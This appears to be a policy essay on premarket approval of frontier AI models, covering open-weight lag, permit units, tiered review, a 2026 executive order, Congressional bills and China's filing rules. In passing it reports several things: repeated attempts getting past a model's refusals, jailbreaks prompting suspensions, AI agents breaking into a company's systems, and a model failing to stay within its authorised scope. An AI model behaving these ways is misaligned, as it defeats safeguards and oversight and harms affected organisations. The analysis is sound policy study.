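On these figures, a one-year review would mean the public first gets the capability from a model that its developer can't monitor or recall. Safeguards on such a model are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run of the network exercise cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

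The inference is weakest in its assumption that the open-weight model would arrive on the same date anyway. Developers can train a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, and they can learn from a competitor's product once it is public. If the closed model stays in review, they have to wait for some of that help. Let *d* be the share of the delay that passes on to the open-weight model. The closed model's lead is then

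*G* − (1 − *d*) × *L*

Suppose an open-weight model normally comes out four months after a comparable closed model, and let *d* be the fraction of the closed model's review delay that also delays the open-weight model. With a one-year review, the closed model still comes out first if *d* is more than two-thirds. With a six-month review, *d* has to be more than one-third. Nobody has measured *d*. It could be small if open-weight developers mostly make their own progress, or if they can learn enough from models released in countries without a review.

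The gap may also be larger than Epoch's average suggests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, and a closed model held for a six-month review would still come out before a comparable open-weight one. The post adds that companies hosting open-weight models for customers may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

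Models with similar scores don't necessarily have the same abilities, either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI says that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Epoch has since reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

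AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A review that delays defenders' access to a model uses up that time, and a long one could use up all of it. A regulator could avoid this by letting security teams use the model during the review. Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article says that the White House's voluntary reviews of closed models reportedly don't cover open ones so far.

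### What a regulator can still control

Defenders of approval can argue that few companies are able to train a frontier model, so a regulator can know them all. This holds for the most advanced models, but less so for those a few months behind. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released less than six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 11 times less, though the two models are under two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss both. A lower threshold would cover Kimi K2.5, but the rule would be harder to enforce because its developer is in China.

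Hosted models, which run on a company's own computers, are easier to control. The company has to advertise, take payments and answer requests over the internet, so an official can find the service by using it. If a regulator orders the company to stop, every customer loses access at once. Regulators could likewise stop cloud companies from hosting an unapproved open-weight model for businesses, most of which would probably not go to the trouble of running it themselves.

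A government can also put pressure on vendors through their buyers, as the United States did with its purchasing rule for Common Criteria products. Another option is a law making companies liable for harm done with an unapproved model. Banks and hospitals would then have a reason to avoid such a model even if it was better, but criminals would not.

Governments can also restrict the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. A foreign developer that needs them might agree to a review in order to buy them. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips for years, which may be one reason their models trail. But those models have stayed within months of the frontier, so chip controls alone would not be enough to make foreign developers accept a year-long review.

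None of these measures works against someone who already has a copy of the parameters. The same problem defeated the Indian and Brazilian authorities, because farmers can save soybeans from a harvest to use as seed, and each farmer who does becomes a new source. Parameters are even harder to police. A farmer needs a growing season to multiply seed and has to plant it in a field, where an inspector can test it. Anyone with a model file can copy it in hours and run it on a private computer, and the model's output may not show where it came from. Indian officials learned of Navbharat 151 after about three seasons, and only because it survived bollworms that had ruined the fields around it.

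## What an approval covers: a version, a model family or a developer

The more often a developer has to ask for permission, the more it gains by avoiding the rule. Premise 3 of the argument against approval is that a developer would have to ask for every new model. Whether that is true depends on what one permit covers (the unit of approval), which could be a single version of a model, a family of related versions, or the developer itself.

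Suppose a full review takes 90 days and a developer ships six versions of one model line in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic has released its Opus models. Under a family permit, the agency fully reviews the first version, then spends 10 days on each later version, checking whether it is riskier than the one it fully reviewed. A version that fails the check gets a full review too.

| What one permit covers | Days of review in the year | How long a version waits |
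|---|---|---|
| One version | 6 × 90 = 540 | 90 days |
| A family, if all five later versions pass the check | 90 + 5 × 10 = 140 | 90 days for the first, 10 for each of the others |
| A family, if only one of the five passes | 90 + 5 × 10 + 4 × 90 = 500 | 90 days for the first, 10 for the one that passes, 100 for the other four |
| The developer | 90, for the licence | none, once the developer has its licence |

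A family permit cuts the agency's work by about three-quarters if the later versions resemble the first, but by only 7% if most of them don't. It shortens the average wait if fewer than 89% of later versions fail the check (1 − 10 ÷ 90). If the check took 45 days instead of 10, the break-even point would drop to 50%.

OpenAI's releases suggest that many versions would fail a check that allowed no gain in general capability. Of the four that followed GPT-5, only GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so the other three would have gone to full review. A check for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would probably let more versions through, because a model can get better at writing or arithmetic without getting better at anything dangerous. Premise 3 therefore describes one possible rule, but the alternative, a family permit, works well only if the regulator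 can quickly tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one.

### Crops: many varieties, but new reviews for combinations

EU crop permits can cover a transformation event, without requiring a new permit for each new variety that contains it, because an event is easy to identify. A laboratory can test seed for the inserted DNA and the neighboring DNA. If a company inserts the same gene at a different place in the genome, that is a new event and needs a new permit, since the insertion may have disturbed other genes.

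Permits for single events do not cover a plant that combines them, mainly because the inserted traits might interact. For example, two insecticidal proteins could be more toxic together than either is alone. A company with permits for six events therefore needs a seventh permit to sell maize that combines them, and that application goes through the same assessment and committee votes.

Combinations also multiply. Farmers usually grow maize from hybrid seed, and the inserted genes separate in the next generation, so the harvested grain can contain any selection of the events in the seed. With *n* events, the number of possible combinations of two or more is

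2ⁿ − *n* − 1

Three events can be combined in 4 ways and six in 57. One application can cover all the combinations, and EFSA can usually judge the smaller ones from its findings on the single events and on the full set. Even so, companies have to wait years to sell a new combination, though they can bring out new varieties freely. AI developers make new combinations all the time by connecting models to tools and to each other.

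### Medical software: permission for planned changes

The FDA faced frequent updates when manufacturers began putting machine learning into medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to file again. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days, according to the *2025 Year in Review* by the consultancy Innolitics. A manufacturer that retrained its software several times a year could spend most of the year waiting for clearance.

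In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The procedure in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
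2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. The protocol fixes the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.
4. After approval, it follows the protocol for each change. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, keeps a record and updates the label, without asking the FDA. If the version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

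A significant change outside the plan, or a planned change that departs from the protocol, probably needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually does too.

The FDA illustrates this with an invented intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If testing shows that the retrained monitor does this, the manufacturer can release it at once. In a variation, the retrained monitor can also predict instability, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contained no test for prediction, so the manufacturer has to file again.

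Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (how often it recognises the disease) and specificity (how often it correctly rules it out). The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

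The FDA's scheme guards against small changes adding up to a large one. The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the previous version. A competitor seeking clearance on the grounds that its product is equivalent to an existing device must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

Few manufacturers use the plans, though the counts conflict. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 devices for 2024 alone, and Innolitics gives 30 of 295 for 2025. The 2024 and 2025 counts total 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found over three years,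 so the researchers must have counted differently or missed some. By any of these counts, at least five devices in six have no plan.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One possibility is that manufacturers don't intend to change their devices much. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing adaptive medical AI, notes that they generally lock their models after authorisation. Another possibility is that they can't describe next year's improvements precisely enough to write a test for them.

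Frontier developers would have more trouble with a change plan. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA can judge a plan for a monitor because the monitor does one job, and the manufacturer can measure how well it does it. A frontier model has thousands of uses. Its developer expects the next version to be better, but often doesn't know at what. Unexpected abilities like the one in the FDA's example are an ordinary result of training a larger model.

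The monitor's manufacturer files again because it wants to advertise the new ability, but no developer advertises that its model has become better at designing a pathogen. An AI regulator would therefore need a rule triggered by test results rather than by the developer's claims.

### The EU Code: comparison with an earlier model

The EU's AI Act has an exemption for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices, that works much like a change plan. A provider that defined a change in its original assessment doesn't need a new assessment when it makes the change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be.

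For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU relies on comparison with an earlier model. The rules are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory assesses its own model for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, and sends a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It doesn't have to wait for an answer, so this isn't premarket approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must go through this process before releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one.

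A developer can do less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is normally one that the developer knows well and has already taken through the full process. The new model's scores on benchmarks relevant to the risk can be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

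Comparing a successor with a reference model on benchmarks could be the quick check that a family permit needs, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the reference model already scores close to the maximum, a much more capable successor can't score noticeably higher and will appear equally safe. Models outgrow benchmarks within a few years, so a regulator would have to keep replacing the tests. Second, the developer makes the comparison itself, and the less closely it looks, the fewer differences it will find. An agency could correct for this by running the comparison, which would add a short wait.

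The Code's rule on updating reports deals with evidence that has gone out of date. A developer must revise its report when it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because:

- it has trained the model further, given it new tools or let it use more computation per answer
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident
- researchers have developed better ways to test for the risk

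If a developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

Under the Code, a developer's duties depend on whether the risk has changed, regardless of the model's name or version number. This fits the technology better than requiring a permit for each version, but the developer still decides which changes matter.

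### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they release. Their sample text would cover any company that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

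Ball and Ramakrishnan's case starts from the difficulty of identifying dangerous models by a technical measure. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly not have been covered. The o1 models also did better when they had more time to work on a question, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't capture. Caputo (2025) likewise argues that rules based on the scale of a model's initial training lose their justification as progress comes from other sources. Training computation is also hard to count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

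They also compare AI companies with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI services are more like banking, because the developer keeps running and changing the model. Some risks also don't belong to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or it might have a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot. Each model might pass its own review, and the danger would come from using them together. EFSA looks for this kind of interaction when a company combines approved events.

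The proposal also does not require a definition of "new model". A developer would report at regular intervals on the abilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. It would also disclose, as it made them, major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say whether a developer should need a licence. Their framework could support anything from disclosure to the inspections and operating licences that nuclear plants need. A milder option between these is a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. A Lawfare article discusses this option and says the US executive branch is considering it. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms without approving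 each trade. A Cato Institute article describes it as a framework that moves at the pace of its industry.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies the law doesn't cover. This problem is serious because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and a company as efficient as Moonshot appears to have been with Kimi K2.5 might spend far less than $1 billion a year.

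Licensing a developer removes the wait for each model, but it also removes the outside review before each release. Suppose a regulator had licensed Anthropic in January 2026 after reviewing its security and testing methods. Three months later Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than its earlier models. The licence would have allowed a general release. Anthropic chose to limit access, but a less careful licensee could have released a similar model to everyone.

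The duty to disclose major decisions would help only if the developer recognised the jump in time and the regulator had the power to stop the release. A regulator that could only withdraw the licence might hesitate, because that would cut off every customer of every model the company sells. Refusing a permit for one new model would be a much smaller step.

A regulator could combine these units of approval by licensing the developer for what changes slowly, such as its security, staff checks and test protocol, and requiring each new version to pass the protocol. Only a version that failed, or did something the protocol had no test for, would need a full review. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that the regulator would approve a set of tests for dangerous abilities without knowing what the changes would be. The arrangement would depend heavily on those tests, and Carpenter and Ezell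 doubt that anyone can write them yet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing rules by a Washington think tank, finds that they differ in what they govern, so a developer may have to satisfy rules for several units at once.

### Four hard cases

It is often unclear whether a developer has made a new model. This is what each kind of permit would require in four common cases:

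| What happens | Permit for one version | Permit for a family | Licence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same parameters get new tools | No review if the permit covers the parameters; a full review if it covers the whole system | A check with the tools switched on | No review; a disclosure if the tools add a lot of ability |
| Somebody fine-tunes a copy | A full review of each copy | A check of the copy's abilities and refusals | No review if the licensed developer did it; a customer may fall outside the law |
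| A developer distils a smaller model | A full review, unless the model is below a size threshold | A check against the larger model, if the same company made both | No review; the licence covers models of any size |
| A new training run keeps the old name | A full review, unless the regulator goes by the name | A full review, because the old findings don't carry over | No review; a disclosure as a major decision |

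A permit for one version of a model works worst when the model gains new tools. A language model that can only write text may become much more dangerous once it can run code and use the internet, even though its parameters are the same. Reviewing the whole system would catch this, but ten possible tools give 1,013 combinations of two or more. A regulator could instead test the model with every tool switched on and treat the result as an upper limit on the danger. The permit would then list the tools it allows, much as *Certified Safe* proposes a card stating the conditions under which a model may operate. Customers could still add tools that the developer never sees.

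For fine-tuning, the family permit is the only one of the three that looks practical. Customers can make thousands of fine-tuned copies, as Carpenter warned in discussing low-rank adaptation, and no agency could fully review each one. Most copies are harmless, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the customer didn't intend it. The company that hosts the copies could run an automatic check on each before it goes into use. With an open-weight model, nobody hosts all the copies, and the people who make them probably don't spend enough to need a licence. A regulator would do better to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and to test such a model without them before release.

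A distilled model's size is not a reliable guide to its abilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends also counting the computation that went into the larger "teacher" model, which would stop a developer from using distillation to get below a threshold. The count doesn't show whether the small model is safe, because the model may have learned the teacher's skills without its refusals. A check on a model family therefore has to cover both skills and refusals. A rival that distils a model from the answers of another company's product can't rely on that company's approval, because it doesn't know how the teacher was built or what the reviewers found.

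Google came close to the last case when it redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A permit tied to the name would have let the replacement through without review. A regulator could prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and requiring the developer to report which fingerprint is behind each name. Because even a trivial update changes the fingerprint, the regulator could tell from it that the model is different but not whether the difference matters.

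## Short and tiered reviews before release

Tiered review sets the depth and length of each review by the product's risk class. A regulator can shorten the average wait without rushing the hard cases if it examines risky products fully and the rest lightly. The quick check under a family permit is one example of tiered review.

Tiered review requires somebody to sort the products first, using a test that takes much less work than the review itself. Mistakenly putting a dangerous product in the light tier can harm people, while putting a harmless one in the full tier loses the developer sales and makes customers wait. Officials usually hear about needless waiting much sooner than they hear about harm, because developers complain at once, while nobody may ever trace a harm back to the sorting.

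Suppose an agency sorts 100 models a year, and ten of them are dangerous enough to need a 90-day review. Sorting takes five days. If the test flags nine of the ten along with nine harmless models, 18 models get the full review, and the average wait is

5 + 0.18 × 90 ≈ 21 days

One dangerous model goes out after five days. A more cautious test might flag all ten, but also 36 harmless models. The average wait would then be

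5 + 0.46 × 90 ≈ 46 days

Catching the tenth dangerous model requires 28 more full reviews, which add up to 2,520 days of waiting for the developers. That could be well worth the delay if the model would help someone attack a power grid. But the agency would need about two and a half times as many reviewers, and without them models would have to queue for review.

### How the EU sorts gene-edited plants

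Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. EU law has treated gene-edited plants like other genetically modified crops, so a plant with one altered letter of DNA needs the same kind of permit as MON 810. Rules the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 divide these plants into two categories.

Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The European Commission's 2023 proposal limited such a plant to 20 changes, and an ordinary insertion or substitution to 20 DNA letters. The applicant has to show that the plant meets the criteria, not that it is safe. Every other gene-edited plant belongs to category 2 and needs an EFSA assessment and a permit.

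The French food safety agency, ANSES, objected that the number and size of the genetic changes are a poor guide to risk. EFSA replied in 2024 that plants with this many changes of this kind already arise in ordinary breeding, so the risks should be similar. The two positions are fairly close, because a tiny edit can have a large effect and breeders have also long produced comparable changes without such review. Negotiators partly addressed the objection in December 2025 by agreeing to keep plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide out of category 1, however small the edit.

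If officials put a harmful plant in category 1, farmers and consumers suffer most of the harm, and they might never learn the cause because food from these plants needs no special label. Putting a harmless plant in category 2 could leave the company waiting for years.

Tiers also take time to set up. Under the 2023 proposal, the law would apply two years after it entered into force. If the final text keeps that interval, companies will first use category 1 around mid-2028, five years after the Commission proposed it.

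Many AI proposals sort models by training computation, which, like the count of DNA changes, is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The United States has tried to sort models by directly testing what they can do.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify.

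If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Their early access is meant to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no review for models below the threshold.

This is a review window, a fixed maximum period before release in which a government may examine a model. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, so the public waits longer, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. A model that spent 30 days with the government and 30 with partners would reach the public after 60 days, longer than the median lead of 49 days.

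An earlier version gave the government 90 days. The White House planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump said that day that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead, as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had won a delay but "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. That assessment understates the importance of the shorter window, since only the 90-day version would have lasted longer than a frontier model's typical lead.

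Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Developers don't have to take part, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release.

The agencies had 60 days to write the detailed framework. Just before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covered and who had seen it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*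 (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read it, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published.

Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify keeping the deadlines and procedures secret too. A small developer can't plan a release around a review whose rules only its larger rivals know.

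Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, an argument that depends on what happens to developers that refuse. Section 5 of the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them to take two models off the market. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Given these actions, a developer would be taking a serious risk by treating the 30 days as optional.

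Legally, the order still falls short of approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because a developer could release its model without taking part. In practice the difference has become small, and developers face something like a licence without the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

### Models held back in 2026

The Commerce Department's action of 12 June relied on a rarely used export control power. According to a letter to the administration from five Democratic senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

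The department cited a national security concern but didn't disclose what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

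OpenAI later held back two models voluntarily. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It also paused some of its training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified the model as critical, and OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

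| Model | Who held it back | Length of the hold | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days | a jailbreak |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 14 days for selected partners, 18 for others | a jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 days from the warning to the first release | possible critical hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | no new date when Reuters reported it | did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

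Eighteen days is more than a third of a typical lead, yet the senators complain less about the length than about the lack of warning. They argue that customers who can't predict a suspension will plan around it, perhaps by choosing Chinese models. They cite the share price of a Chinese developer, which roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence that customers switched, because a share price reflects what investors expect and other news may have moved it. The senators also mention that Hugging Face used a Chinese model after the attack by OpenAI's agents, but it did so because American models refused to help.

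The June hold was also closer to a product recall than to a premarket review because people were already using the models. A review before release might have found the same jailbreak, but people keep inventing new ones, so a regulator with a 30-day window would still need rules for handling those found after release.

GPT-6 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes wait about a month when no law requires it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for short review windows because the fault was in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI would have to correct it before any reviewer could usefully approve the model. The June order provides only for a government test of hacking skill, which might not have found the fault.

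### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the proposals for reviewing frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would make a short review window before release compulsory.

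| Bill | What happens before release | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | the NSA reviews the model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | the NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out first | introduced on 10 November, in committee |
| MONITOR Act | the developer obtains approval, with testing by independent verifiers | the new regulator | newly introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
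| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the company test the model, including before internal use | the Commerce Secretary | discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | the developer publishes a report on abilities and risks | the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | in committee since July, with a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

In September, opponents blocked a proposal to give the government 45 days of access to models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would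 override stronger state laws.

The American AI Security Act is the closest to the June order, but it is compulsory, covers help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, and applies again when a developer substantially modifies a model. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing companies lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

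The FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by developer rather than by model. According to Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when deploying it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain an independent verification organisation with access to its records at any time. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary.

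The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A developer that defied the order throughout a typical 49-day lead could owe up to $490 million, at $10 million a day for one violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The intervention would be short and limited to exceptional cases, so no developer would face a routine wait.

The FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without the formal support of her original Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

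Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. He prefers voluntary measures such as the September accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

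If passed, the SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. At the recent rate, the lead would change hands about 11 times before then. Critics who worry about slow reviews tend to overlook this delay, though it would be much longer than any review window in these bills.

### China's filing duty

China has required something close to premarket approval for public chatbots since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and file the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office checks the results and passes the file to the national office. The rule is formally a filing requirement, but a provider that opens to the public without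 completing it risks an order to shut the service down.

The technical requirements issued in 2024 set numerical pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as banned political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. In a sample, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit penalises excessive caution, which is unusual in safety rules.

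The measures set no deadline for the regulator to respond, and Chinese lawyers who handle filings commonly advise clients to allow three to six months, which is two to four times the typical lead. The regulator accepted 238 services in 2024, or about 20 a month. A company that builds its service on a model another provider has already filed falls under a lighter tier and only has to register locally.

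The way updates are handled makes this workable for companies that release new models every few months. After an important update, the provider has to repeat its own safety assessment. The regulator's public lists name services and model lines, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, not individual versions. In effect, the provider holds a permit for the whole service or model line and does most of the later checking itself.

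Chinese developers have kept releasing models quickly under a regime whose opening review takes months, which counts against premise 3. Their record is much weaker evidence that such a regime catches dangerous abilities. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot says to the public. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a developer that only publishes weights for others to run is arguably not providing a service. A regulator that wanted to find new hacking skills would need different tests and have to repeat them itself for each major version.

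### What testers can find in 30 days

Thirty days is enough for tests that already exist and that a computer can run, including the hacking exercises on which the June order relies. It also allows a search for fairly rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *q* of its runs. The chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so testers who want a 95% chance of seeing it at least once need roughly

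*n* = 3 ÷ *q*

Testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run in 1,000. If each run takes eight hours and they have 50 copies of the model working at once, they complete 150 runs a day and finish in 20 days. A fault that appears in one run in 10,000 would take them 200 days, or 30 days with about 330 copies. More computing power can shorten the search, though somebody still has to read the suspicious results.

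Finding a weakness and repairing it is harder to speed up. Testers look for a jailbreak, the developer changes the safeguards, and the testers try again. If a round takes ten days, a 30-day window has room for three rounds, and extra testers wouldn't add many more. Trials with human volunteers may not fit in that window at all.

Regulators can't run a test that nobody has designed, however long the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act for relying on evaluation methods that don't yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and AI self-improvement. Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. A regulator might learn more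 by working on evaluation methods between reviews than by extending each review.

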